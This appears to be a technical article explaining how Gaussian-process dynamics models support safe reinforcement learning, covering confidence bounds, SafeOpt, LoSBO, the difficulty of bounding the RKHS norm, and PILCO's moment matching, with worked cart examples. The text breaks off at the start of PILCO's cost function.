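# Gaussian-process dynamics models for safe reinforcement learning, and why they stay with small problems

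## What a Gaussian-process dynamics model is

In reinforcement learning, a controller acts on a system, observes the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Model-based reinforcement learning uses the recorded trials to build a dynamics model, a function that predicts the system's next state from its current state and action, and then plans with that model. A Gaussian process (GP) is one kind of dynamics model. It gives each prediction a standard deviation, which is small near the recorded data and large far from it. Safe reinforcement learning, which forbids certain outcomes both during and after learning, uses this standard deviation to avoid actions with unpredictable consequences. GPs also have a reputation for suiting only small systems and small datasets, and how far that is true depends a good deal on how the model works.

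### Learning to control a system with unknown dynamics

The state is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. For a pole hinged to a cart these are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The action is whatever the controller can set, here a horizontal force on the cart. Time runs in steps, and a run of $T$ steps makes an episode. With $x_t$ for the state and $u_t$ for the action, the system obeys

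$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t) + w_t,$$

where $f$ is the transition function, which nobody knows in advance, and $w_t$ is random noise. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. The constraint might require that the pole stay within some angle, or that a robot not hit a wall.

A fall that is harmless in a simulator may break a real machine. The algorithm still has to take some risk, because it can improve only by trying new actions, and its data contain the least information about those. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that when the dynamics are unknown, every interaction is in effect exploratory and may end in catastrophe. They add that the problem is ill-posed without prior knowledge, since no policy can count as safe if the dynamics $f$ could be anything. Safe exploration therefore always starts from some prior knowledge,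 such as a simulator, an old dataset or a rough physical model.

"Safe" has two common meanings in this literature. Vignola and colleagues use expected-cost safety. They attach a cost $c(x,u)$ to each state and action and require that the average total over an episode stay under a limit $d$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(x_t,u_t)\Big] \le d,$$

for the policy of every learning episode, including the early ones. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, use state-wise safety: from every permitted starting state, the probability that all the states along the way lie in the safe set must be at least $1-\varepsilon$.

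Suppose each step that a robot spends on the floor has a cost of 1, and the limit on expected cost is $d=1$. A policy that keeps the robot upright in nine episodes out of ten, and leaves it on the floor for ten steps in the tenth, has an expected cost of exactly 1 and passes. The same policy fails state-wise safety with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, because the robot falls ten times as often as allowed. This is why Goodall and Belardinelli consider constraints that hold only in expectation unsuitable where safety is critical. A policy can also satisfy state-wise safety and exceed the expected-cost limit. If an episode has 1,000 steps, a robot that falls at the first step in one episode out of a hundred, and stays down, meets the state-wise requirement but has an expected cost of about 10.

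### A distribution over functions

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions that narrows as data arrive, whereas ordinary curve fitting picks one function. In the chapter *Regression* of the standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, Rasmussen and Williams (2006) formally define a GP as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. Here the random variables are the values of the unknown function, one for each possible input. For any five inputs, the model treats the five function values as a draw from a five-dimensional Gaussian.

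Two ingredients fix the distribution. The mean function $m(z)$ is the guess before any data, often simply zero. The kernel $k(z,z')$ is the covariance between the function's values at the inputs $z$ and $z'$, and so says how much a measurement at one tells about the other. The most common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

$$k(z,z') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{r^2}{2\ell^2}\right), \qquad r = |z-z'|.$$

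The signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ sets how far the function typically deviates from its prior mean. The length-scale $\ell$ is roughly how far the input must move before the function's value can change much. Two function values have a correlation of 0.61 when their inputs are one length-scale apart, and 0.01 when they are three apart.

Functions drawn from this prior have derivatives of every order, which is a strong thing to believe about a machine. Rasmussen and Williams report the statistician Michael Stein's objection that such smoothness is unrealistic for many physical processes, and his preference for the Matérn family of kernels. Its two most used members are

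$$k_{3/2}(r) = \sigma_f^2\Big(1+\tfrac{\sqrt3\,r}{\ell}\Big)e^{-\sqrt3\,r/\ell}, \qquad k_{5/2}(r) = \sigma_f^2\Big(1+\tfrac{\sqrt5\,r}{\ell}+\tfrac{5r^2}{3\ell^2}\Big)e^{-\sqrt5\,r/\ell}.$$

The first kernel describes functions that are differentiable once, and the second describes functions that are differentiable twice. Differentiability here is in the mean-square sense, which averages over the random functions. Neither kernel describes a jump, such as the abrupt change of velocity when a foot strikes the ground.

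These choices are too important to leave to software defaults. Duvenaud says in *The Kernel Cookbook* that the kernel determines almost all of a GP's generalisation properties, meaning its behaviour at inputs where it has no data. Safe exploration depends on the model's predictions at those inputs.

### Conditioning on data

Suppose there are $n$ measurements $y_1,\dots,y_n$ at inputs $z_1,\dots,z_n$, each carrying Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_w^2$. Under the prior, the measurements and the unknown value $f(z)$ at a new input are jointly Gaussian. Conditioning a Gaussian on some of its components gives another Gaussian, with a mean and a variance in closed form:

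$$\mu_n(z) = m(z) + \mathbf{k}(z)^\top (K+\sigma_w^2 I)^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m}),$$
$$\sigma_n^2(z) = k(z,z) - \mathbf{k}(z)^\top (K+\sigma_w^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(z).$$

The vector $\mathbf{k}(z)$ holds the kernel values between the new input and each of the old ones, so it measures how relevant each measurement is. The matrix $K$ holds the kernel values among the old inputs, and its inverse makes measurements taken close together share their influence, so the same information isn't counted twice. Adding $\sigma_w^2$ on the diagonal keeps the model from fitting the noise. Inverting the matrix takes time that grows with the cube of $n$. The last factor, $\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m}$, is the difference between the measurements and the prior guess, so the posterior mean is the prior guess plus a weighted sum of these differences.

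In the second formula, $k(z,z)$ is the variance before any data, and the subtracted term is the reduction due to the data. The measured values $\mathbf{y}$ do not appear in the formula, so with the kernel and noise level fixed, a GP's uncertainty depends only on the measurement locations. Unexpected values can widen it only if they lead to a change in the kernel's settings.

For example, a model might predict the change in a cart's velocity, in arbitrary units, after a motor gives it a push of size $z$. A push of 1 produced a change of 0.5, and a push of 3 produced a change of 0.9. The model assumes a zero prior mean, a squared-exponential kernel with $\sigma_f=1$ and $\ell=1$, and noise with standard deviation $\sigma_w=0.1$.

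For a push of 2, halfway between, the kernel value to each measurement is $e^{-1/2}=0.607$. The two measurements lie two length-scales apart, so their kernel value is $e^{-2}=0.135$, and

$$K+\sigma_w^2 I=\begin{pmatrix}1.01 & 0.135\\ 0.135 & 1.01\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $\mathbf{k}(z)^\top$ by the inverse gives each measurement a weight of 0.530. The mean is $0.530\times0.5+0.530\times0.9=0.74$. The variance is $1-2\times0.530\times0.607=0.36$, a standard deviation of 0.60. The same arithmetic at other inputs gives:

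| Push | Predicted change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (measured) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 3 (measured) | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

At the measured pushes, the standard deviation has dropped from its prior value of 1 to about the noise level. At a push of 6, three length-scales beyond the nearest measurement, the standard deviation is back at 1 and the mean is back at its prior value of zero.

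The standard deviation at the midpoint depends strongly on the length-scale. With $\ell=0.5$, the same two measurements leave it at 0.98, almost what it would be with no measurements. With $\ell=2$, it is 0.19.

### From one output to a whole state

The formulas predict a single number, but a transition changes several, so the usual approach is to use one GP per state coordinate, all with the same inputs. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, set up their algorithm PILCO (Probabilistic Inference for Learning Control) this way. The cart and pole has four state coordinates and one force, so it needs four GPs with five inputs each. Every input has its own length-scale, and a very long length-scale can effectively remove an input that has little influence on the outcome. Each GP then has seven settings (five length-scales,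 a signal variance and a noise variance), for a total of 28. For a known state and action, the four predictions have independent errors.

Deisenroth and colleagues also train the GPs on the change $x_{t+1}-x_t$ instead of on the next state. With a zero prior mean, the model then predicts no change in state far from its training data. Over a short time step, that is a far better default than predicting that every coordinate jumps to zero. An engineer with a simulator or a physical model can do better still by using it as the prior mean, as Vignola and colleagues allow, so that the GP only has to learn the difference between that model and the real system.

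### Two kinds of uncertainty

The standard deviation in the table is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more. The noise $w_t$ is aleatoric, a randomness in the system itself. After a hundred repeats of the push of size 1, the epistemic standard deviation at that input falls from 0.10 to about 0.01, but the next push will still scatter around the mean with a standard deviation of 0.1. A prediction of what the cart will do has to include both sources of uncertainty, so its variance is the sum $\sigma_n^2(z)+\sigma_w^2$.

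A controller has to allow for both noise and epistemic uncertainty when it keeps its distance from a wall, but only epistemic uncertainty gives a reason to explore. An algorithm that confused the two might keep returning to a noisy part of the state space, even though more data would not reduce the noise. The standard GP separates them by assuming that the noise is Gaussian and equally strong everywhere. The split is only approximate if a real system is noisier in some states than in others.

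### Where the length-scales come from

In practice nobody knows $\ell$, $\sigma_f$ or $\sigma_w$ beforehand, and most users fit them to the same data by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model gave to the observed measurements once one has averaged over all the functions in the prior. With a zero prior mean its logarithm is

$$\log p(\mathbf{y}) = -\tfrac12\,\mathbf{y}^\top(K+\sigma_w^2I)^{-1}\mathbf{y} \;-\; \tfrac12\log\left|K+\sigma_w^2I\right| \;-\; \tfrac n2\log 2\pi.$$

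In the Cambridge lecture *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, Rasmussen (2022) interprets the first term as data fit and the second as a penalty on complexity. A very short length-scale lets the curve pass almost exactly through every point, but it also makes the prior so flexible that its probability is spread over many possible datasets, with little on the one observed. The marginal likelihood is therefore higher for a longer length-scale, even though the curve then misses some points slightly.

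Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, warn that the maximisation is non-convex, so a gradient method may stop at a poor local optimum or give different answers from different starting points. They suggest Monte Carlo methods, which average over many plausible settings instead of choosing one.

When data are few, even a perfect optimiser can choose misleading settings. In the cart example, with $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_w$ fixed, the marginal likelihood is highest at a length-scale of about 5. The two measurements are less than twice as probable under $\ell=5$ as under $\ell=1$, which is hardly any evidence, but the change from $\ell=1$ to $\ell=5$ lowers the standard deviation at a push of 6 from 1.00 to 0.40. Two data points are an extreme case, but the settings are fitted to the least data early in learning, when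 safety depends most on an accurate standard deviation. Theoretical guarantees mostly avoid this problem by taking the kernel as given.

### Why a planner should not trust the mean

A planner searches through many candidate plans and keeps the one with the best predicted result. Each prediction is the true result plus some error. Even if the errors average zero across all the plans, the chosen plan's result will be overestimated on average, because overestimating a plan's result makes the planner more likely to choose it. Errors are largest away from the data, so the search tends to end up there. Researchers call this model exploitation. It affects constraints in the same way as rewards, since some plans look safe only because the model's predictions about them are wrong.

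The cart shows it in miniature. Suppose the planner wants the largest possible change in velocity, subject to a limit of 1.2, and uses the fitted length-scale of 5. The posterior mean rises beyond the last measurement and peaks at about 1.06, for a push of 5.5. A planner that looks only at the mean chooses this push, although nobody has ever tried one larger than 3. The standard deviation there is 0.33, so the mean plus two standard deviations comes to 1.73, well over the limit. For a push of 3 the same sum is 1.07. A planner that demands this margin rejects 5.5 and stays nearer to what it has seen. (Two standard deviations is a rule of thumb for a single input, and a proof of safety needs a more careful multiplier.)

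A GP's mean prediction is also hazardous far from the data, where it returns to the prior mean. If the GP models changes in state and its prior mean is zero, this means predicting that nothing will change. A planner that uses only the mean would therefore treat a violent action in an unexplored state as harmless. Only the GP's standard deviation indicates that the prediction is unreliable.

Deisenroth and colleagues tested the effect of removing model uncertainty from PILCO. On a simulated cart and pole, where the controller must swing the pole up and balance it, they compared the full version with one that made long-term predictions from the GP's posterior mean alone. The full version succeeded in 94.52% of cases and the mean-only version in none. They explain that random early trials seldom bring the pole near its target, so the model has to extrapolate. Predictions chained from a single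 guessed function then become arbitrary, leaving the planner almost no gradient for improving the controller. This differs somewhat from a planner exploiting the model's errors. The task also had no safety constraint, so the experiment is evidence that a GP's mean is a poor guide by itself, but it doesn't show how often a planner would use the mean's errors to break a rule.

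## How the model's uncertainty becomes a safety guarantee

If the prior is right, the true value at any single input lies within two standard deviations of the mean about 95% of the time. But a planner compares thousands of inputs and repeats the search after every episode, so the chance that at least one true value falls outside its interval is much larger than 5%. A safety proof therefore requires a calibrated model, meaning one whose intervals contain the true dynamics at all inputs and all times simultaneously, with a stated probability.

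The 95% is also an average over all the functions in the prior, whereas a real machine has one transition function, fixed but unknown. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, argue that robust control needs a guarantee for that one function, where only the noise in the data is random. Statisticians call this a frequentist guarantee. It still depends on prior knowledge, here a limit on how complex the function may be.

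### Measuring complexity with the kernel

The measure of complexity is the RKHS norm. Take a function built from kernel bumps centred at inputs $z_i$, with weights $\alpha_i$:

$$f(z)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(z,z_i), \qquad \|f\|_k^2=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(z_i,z_j).$$

Sums like this, together with their limits of finite norm, make up the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Under a squared-exponential kernel with $\sigma_f=1$, a single bump with height 1 and the same width as the kernel has a norm of 1. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, treat the norm as a measure of smoothness because it limits how much the function's values at two inputs can differ. Under the same kernel, a function of norm $B$ stays between $-B$ and $B$, and its slope never exceeds $B/\ell$. The converse is false, since a function with a corner can satisfy both limits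 and still have an infinite norm.

### The confidence theorem

Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, proved the first theorem of the kind that safe exploration needs, and Chowdhury and Gopalan later made its intervals far narrower. Both were studying how to find the maximum of an unknown function from noisy trials. Vignola and colleagues state the later result for a transition function with $d_x$ state coordinates. Suppose that each coordinate of $f$, after subtraction of the prior mean, has an RKHS norm of at most $B$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

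$$|f_j(z)-\mu_{n,j}(z)|\le\beta_n\,\sigma_{n,j}(z)$$

for every input $z$, every coordinate $j$ and every number of measurements $n$, where

$$\beta_n = B+\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_n+1+\ln(d_x/\delta)\big)}.$$

The symbol $\gamma_n$ stands for the maximum information gain, the most that $n$ measurements could reduce uncertainty about the function:

$$\gamma_n=\max_{z_1,\dots,z_n}\tfrac12\ln\det\big(I+\sigma_w^{-2}K\big).$$

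In the cart example, with $\sigma_f=1$ and $\sigma_w=0.1$, one measurement gives an information gain of 2.3. A second measurement of the same push adds only 0.34, while one several length-scales away adds almost 2.3. Spread-out inputs therefore give the largest total gain, and this maximum grows faster with the number of measurements when the inputs have more dimensions.

The two terms of $\beta_n$ correspond to two sources of error in the posterior mean. Even without noise, the mean can differ from the function between measurements, and that error is at most $B$ standard deviations. Measurement noise causes the rest. Its effect is hard to bound because a learning algorithm chooses each input based on earlier, noisy results, but the square-root term bounds it for every such choice at once. As data arrive, $\beta_n$ rises slowly and $\sigma_n$ falls.

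The formula holds for a particular noise convention, and its multiplier is not valid with a standard deviation computed under another. Vignola and colleagues assume Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_w^2$ and use the same value as the GP's noise variance. Chowdhury and Gopalan allow any noise whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $R$. They multiply the square root by $R$ and set the GP's noise variance to slightly more than 1, whatever the real noise is.

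For a system with two state coordinates, $B=1$, $\gamma_n=10$ and $\delta=0.01$, the multiplier is

$$\beta = 1+\sqrt{2(10+1+\ln 200)}\approx 6.7.$$

The original theorem of Srinivas and colleagues, with the same $B$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$, one output and 100 measurements, gives a multiplier of about 1,500, which is too large for any controller to use. Even 6.7 is well above common practice. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, list published systems that use a constant 2, 3 or 4. They know of no earlier implementation of the safe optimisation methods they study that computes the theoretical value. Another problem with a constant is that it does not grow with the data. *Online Learning in Kernelized Markov Decision Processes* (2018) requires such growth for its confidence sets for unknown transition functions.

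Part of the gap is avoidable. The maximum in $\gamma_n$ is a worst case over all possible inputs, but the actual inputs are already known when a controller needs an interval. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe therefore compute the determinant for the data collected. In their simulations, with 50 measurements and $\delta$ between 0.1 and 0.0001, the multiplier was between 4.2 and 5.0, not far above the usual constants.

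### From intervals to permitted actions

Let $\mathcal F_n$ be the set of all functions that lie inside the intervals after $n$ measurements. The algorithm may run a policy only if the policy meets the constraint under every function in $\mathcal F_n$. By the theorem, the true dynamics are in $\mathcal F_n$ with probability $1-\delta$, and in that case the policy is also safe on the real system. The failure probability $\delta$ covers the entire learning run and does not accumulate from episode to episode. The check under each function must also account for noise in the system.

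The cart shows how strict this rule is. Suppose the average change in velocity must not exceed 1.2, and the engineer knows that the norm is at most 2. The two measurements, 0.5 for a push of 1 and 0.9 for a push of 3, have an information gain of 4.6. Computing the multiplier from the actual data with $\delta=0.01$ gives $\beta\approx6.3$. At a push of 1, the upper limit of the interval is $0.50+6.3\times0.10$, or about 1.12, which is acceptable. At a push of 3 it is about 1.52, so the rule forbids that push. Somebody has already tried it without harm, but one noisy measurement is weak evidence. The rule permits only pushes between about 0.95 and 1.05.

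For a single prediction, the worst case over all functions in $\mathcal F_n$ is one end of an interval. But a policy acts over many steps, and each function leads it to different states, which have different intervals. Vignola and colleagues note that searching for the worst case over many steps is generally intractable, so practical algorithms approximate it.

### Starting safely and moving outwards

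Before any data arrive, the intervals extend $B$ prior standard deviations on either side of the prior mean. If no policy is safe under all the functions that fit inside them, the algorithm has no policy it is allowed to run and cannot collect the data that would narrow the intervals. Vignola and colleagues therefore assume that at least one policy keeps the expected cost below the limit by some margin under every such function. Other methods start from a set of inputs that an engineer already trusts.

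In the cart example, the permitted range is initially 0.95–1.05. If the algorithm measures the push of 1 ten times in all and the average stays at 0.5, the range widens to about 0.89–1.10. The algorithm can then try a push near the upper edge, which will narrow the intervals for slightly larger pushes.

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, makes a systematic procedure of this. It belongs to safe Bayesian optimisation, the search for the best setting of a system through few trials, none of which may be unsafe. The input $x$ might be the settings of a robot's controller and $f(x)$ its performance, which must never fall below a threshold $h$. As Fiedler, Menn and colleagues describe it, SafeOpt begins with a known safe set $S_0$ and a known Lipschitz constant $L$, a limit on how fast $f$ can change. If $\ell_t(x)$ is the lower end of the interval at a certified input $x$, then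 every $x'$ with

$$\ell_t(x)-L\,|x-x'|\ge h$$

is also safe. With $h=0$, $L=2$ and a lower limit of 0.6, the certificate reaches 0.3 in each direction. Among the certified inputs, SafeOpt considers those that might be the best and those whose measurement might enlarge the set. It tries the one with the widest interval, updates the GP and computes the set again.

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves that, on a finite domain, repeated measurements eventually certify every setting reachable from the starting set, up to a chosen accuracy. It also proves that the certified set never extends past what an algorithm with perfect knowledge of the function could reach by the same expansion. SafeOpt will therefore not find an excellent setting that lies beyond a band of unsafe ones. Its guarantee covers only the best setting it can reach safely, so a better starting set may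 improve the result more than additional trials would.

A system that moves through states faces an extra danger, since a safe state may have no safe way out. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause addressed this problem in 2016 for finite Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among a limited number of states. The agent knows where its moves lead but must learn which states are safe. It enters a new state only if the intervals certify that the state is safe and certified paths lead there and back. According to Vignola and colleagues, methods for finite problems have strong guarantees but do not scale well to continuous ones.

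*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) applies a similar rule to continuous systems with unknown dynamics. Its method can start from a single known safe control. It estimates the probability that the system is in the safe region at each moment and the probability that the trajectory ends where a reset is possible. A new control qualifies only if the lower limits on both probabilities are high enough. The method tries the most uncertain qualifying control and stops when none is uncertain enough to be worth a trial. The safety condition applies to each moment separately, which is weaker than a limit on the probability of ever leaving the region. The paper tests the method on a simulated two-dimensional system.

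### When the norm or the kernel is wrong

The safety guarantee depends on $B$, the bound on the RKHS norm, and nobody has a reliable way to find it. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm, including one that treats it as an energy that penalises rapid oscillation, and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge, such as a top speed or a maximum force, into a number for $B$. A year later, in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) still considered a reliable bound impossible at present. Choosing a very large $B$ doesn't solve the problem, because the intervals become so wide that the algorithm cannot certify anything new. An engineer who has no sense of the norm's scale also cannot tell which values are cautious.

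The 2024 study measured what happens when the multiplier is wrong. One test used 100 random functions of norm 10 and drew 10,000 noisy datasets of 100 points from each. With a multiplier of 2, the true function left the intervals somewhere in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 datasets. This count varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 3,882. The test was also hard for a constant multiplier because the data came from between 0 and 1, while the intervals were checked from −2 to 2. Far from the data, two prior standard deviations allow values only up to 2, but a function of norm 10 may reach 10.

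A second test is closer to real use, because SafeOpt chose the inputs itself. The researchers ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function generated in the same way and counted the runs that tried at least one unsafe input.

| Multiplier in SafeOpt | Unsafe runs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 2,862 |
| Computed, with the true norm | 0 |
| Computed, with the norm set to 2.5 | 1,338 |

The computed multipliers used $\delta=0.01$, which permits about 100 failures. With the correct norm there were none, so the theorem is conservative even when its assumptions hold, but not conservative enough to make up for a norm set far too low. These results come from a single artificial function and do not predict failure rates on real machines, but they show that the value of $B$ matters despite the theory's slack.

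The kernel matters just as much, since it defines the norm. The smooth bump $f(z)=e^{-z^2/2}$ has norm 1 under a squared-exponential kernel with $\ell=1$. With $\ell=1.4$ the norm is 1.9, and from $\ell=\sqrt2$ upwards it is infinite, so no value of $B$ makes the theorem apply. In the cart example, the marginal likelihood favoured a length-scale of about 5 based on two measurements. If the true response has features one unit wide, a GP with a length-scale of 5 has no guarantee, and its standard deviations are also much smaller.

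In 2021, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe tested the effect of a wrong length-scale. They generated 50 functions with a length-scale of 0.2 and gave the GP a length-scale of 0.5. For each function they drew 10,000 datasets of 50 noisy points and counted how often the function left the GP's intervals. Two of the 50 functions did so more often than the theorem permits at $\delta=0.1$, six at $\delta=0.01$ and 13 at $\delta=0.0001$. Most functions stayed within the permitted rate. The longer length-scale narrowed the intervals by reducing both the GP's standard deviation and the multiplier applied to it, which fell from 4.45 to 4.16 at $\delta=0.01$. When the test functions were instead random sums of kernel bumps, none exceeded the permitted rate, so a reassuring simulation may only reflect an easy choice of functions.

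They also considered the opposite error, a length-scale that is too short, and concluded that the theorem then holds without change. But a shorter length-scale changes the norm as well as enlarging the space of functions. The bump above has a norm of 1.23 under $\ell=0.5$, so a $B$ of 1 that was correct for the true kernel would be too small for the new one. Underestimating the length-scale is the safer mistake only if $B$ is large enough for the kernel in use.

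For other errors in the kernel, they proved a wider interval that holds if the assumed and true kernels never differ by more than a known amount. It contained every function in every repetition of the failed test, but its average width was about 95. With a unit-variance kernel, a function of norm 2, as in their plotted example, can only take values from −2 to 2, so an interval that wide gives a controller no information.

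### Replies to the problem of the unknown norm

One response is to estimate $B$ from data, but a finite set of points gives only a lower bound on the norm. The smallest-norm function that passes through both cart measurements has a norm of 0.98, but infinitely many functions with larger norms also pass through them. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues make the same objection to numerical methods for estimating the norm. They add that the usual formulas need exact function values, and that in a safety problem even the data for the estimate must come from safe trials.

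Another possibility is to start with a guess for $B$ and double it when the data contradict it. Srinivas and colleagues mention this for ordinary optimisation, and Brogat-Motte and colleagues suggest it as future work for safe learning. In ordinary optimisation, a low first guess loses some reward before it is corrected, but in safe exploration the evidence that it was too low may be an accident. Brogat-Motte and colleagues are more optimistic about prior knowledge than Fiedler and colleagues, and regard a known bound as a reasonable minimal assumption. If no bound is known, they recommend overestimating it and accepting slower exploration. Vignola and colleagues need $B$ only as a limit on the mismatch between the prior mean and the real system. A good simulator makes a small $B$ plausible, but someone still has to choose its value before the robot moves.

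Fiedler, Menn and colleagues prefer to remove the norm from the safety check. Their algorithm LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization) keeps SafeOpt's search but certifies an input $x'$ only if some earlier measurement $y$ at $x$ satisfies

$$y-E-L\,|x-x'|\ge h,$$

where $E$ is the largest possible noise. If $L$ and $E$ are correct, no trial is ever unsafe, whatever the kernel, the length-scale or the multiplier. The GP only helps to choose which safe input to try next, so users can tune it freely. Engineers often have some idea of how fast a quantity can change, from physics or from a detailed simulation.

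The same rule, with the signs reversed for an upper limit, works surprisingly well on the cart. A norm of at most 2 with $\ell=1$ already implies a slope of at most 2. If the noise never exceeds 0.3, which is three standard deviations, the measurement of 0.5 at a push of 1 certifies every push from 0.8 to 1.2, four times the range that the GP intervals allowed. The comparison favours the Lipschitz rule somewhat, because true Gaussian noise has no maximum. LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's proof that exploration will eventually cover the reachable safe set, although its experiments showed no such failure. It certifies a quantity that each trial measures directly, such as a controller's performance, whereas a dynamics model has to predict a sequence of states.

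In 2019, Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche assumed instead that the true function is a random draw from the GP prior, which removes the need for a norm bound. Srinivas and colleagues give the basic argument. A Gaussian variable lies more than $c$ standard deviations from its mean with probability at most $e^{-c^2/2}$, and adding these probabilities over a finite list of inputs bounds the chance that this happens at any of them. For 1,000 inputs, one dataset and $\delta=0.01$, $c=4.8$ is enough. Lederer and colleagues extend the guarantee from a grid to the points in between with a Lipschitz bound that holds with high probability.

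Srinivas and colleagues point out that a random draw from the prior has an infinite RKHS norm with probability 1, because such draws are rougher than the functions in the RKHS, so neither theorem is a special case of the other. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues reject the random-draw assumption for strict safety problems, because its guarantee is an average over many possible systems and the system at hand may be an exception. Whether that objection is decisive depends on how well the prior describes the machines an engineer might plausibly face. Both assumptions require the right kernel. In 2021 Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe called fitting the kernel's length-scales to the same data an important open question, and in 2024 Fiedler, Menn and colleagues wrote that guarantees for this were only slowly emerging.

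## PILCO: learning a control task from seconds of data

Requiring safety under every plausible function takes a lot of computation, because the algorithm has to search for the worst one. *PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) averages over the plausible functions instead. It was designed to learn a control task in as few trials as possible and had no safety constraint. Other researchers later added constraints and used the same kind of prediction to estimate how likely a policy is to violate them.

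### The learning loop

PILCO starts without a simulator, a demonstration or a physical model:

1. Apply random actions to the system for a few seconds and record the transitions.
2. Fit one GP per state coordinate to all the data so far.
3. For the current policy, use the GPs to predict a probability distribution over the state at every step of an episode.
4. Compute the expected cost of these distributions and its derivatives with respect to the policy's parameters.
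5. Adjust the parameters, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the cost stops falling.
6. Run the policy once on the real system, add the new transitions to the data, and go back to step 2.

Only steps 1 and 6 use the real system. The search for a better policy runs in the model, so it takes computing time but doesn't wear the system.

### Predicting from an uncertain state

The GP formulas need an exact input. After the first predicted step the state is uncertain, and so is the action that the policy computes from it. PILCO describes the two together by a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. For one state coordinate, the change $\Delta$ over the next step then has the density

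$$p(\Delta)=\int \mathcal N\big(\Delta;\,\mu_n(z),\,\sigma_n^2(z)\big)\;\mathcal N(z;\,\mu,\Sigma)\,dz.$$

For any fixed input $z$, the first factor is a Gaussian. But its mean and variance are nonlinear functions of $z$, so the integral mixes infinitely many Gaussians with different centres and widths. The mixture has no closed form, and using it as the input for the next step would make the next integral harder.

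Moment matching replaces the mixture by the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, which do have closed forms. The squared-exponential kernel has the shape of a Gaussian, and the product of two Gaussians is another Gaussian that one can integrate exactly. For a single input with variance $s^2$ and a zero prior mean, the predicted mean is

$$\mu_\Delta=\sum_i \beta_i\,\frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sqrt{1+s^2/\ell^2}}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(z_i-\mu)^2}{2(\ell^2+s^2)}\Big),\qquad \boldsymbol\beta=(K+\sigma_w^2I)^{-1}\mathbf y.$$

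This is the usual GP mean with every kernel bump made lower and wider. The variance has two parts,

$$\sigma_\Delta^2=\mathbb E_z\big[\sigma_n^2(z)\big]+\operatorname{Var}_z\big[\mu_n(z)\big],$$

the model's average uncertainty over the possible inputs and the spread of its mean prediction across them. System noise adds its own variance. With several coordinates, PILCO also computes their covariances, because an uncertain input makes their predictions depend on one another. It then adds the predicted change to the current state, allowing for the correlation between the two, and repeats the calculation for the next step.

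In the cart example, a push of exactly 3 gives a predicted change of 0.89 with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the push is instead uncertain, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, moment matching gives a predicted change with a mean of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.59. The mean falls because many of the possible pushes lie away from the data, where the GP's prediction returns towards zero. The standard deviation rises mainly because the GP's predictions for those pushes are uncertain.

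Linearisation, which needs less computation than moment matching, replaces the GP's mean by its tangent at the central input and uses the GP's uncertainty at that input only. For the same uncertain push it gives 0.89 with a standard deviation of 0.14, which is far too small. Deisenroth and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated cart and pole, where moment matching led to success in about 95% of test runs and linearisation in about 83%. They attribute the difference largely to linearisation's underestimated variances, which made the policy search more likely to stop at a poor solution.

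Moment matching keeps only the distribution's mean and covariance. In the cart example, the exact distribution has a narrow peak and heavy tails, and the matched Gaussian has neither. The probability of a change above 1.2 is 20% under the Gaussian but about 14% under the exact distribution. For a change above 2.5, the probabilities are 0.12% and 0.19%. So the approximation can overstate a common risk and understate a rare one in the same prediction.

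Moment matching also merges separate clusters into one. If a robot might pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, a single Gaussian fitted to both paths is centred on the obstacle. Deisenroth and colleagues saw predicted paths divide like this early in learning on a double pendulum. PILCO then learned a controller that kept the paths together, because a wide Gaussian near the target has a high expected cost. The final predictions were good, but the early ones were poor, when least was known about the system. Goodall and Belardinelli still used moment matching for their safety shield in 2026.

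### Expected cost and its gradient

PILCO's cost depends only on the distance $d$ between the state and a target,

$$c=1-\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\Big),$$

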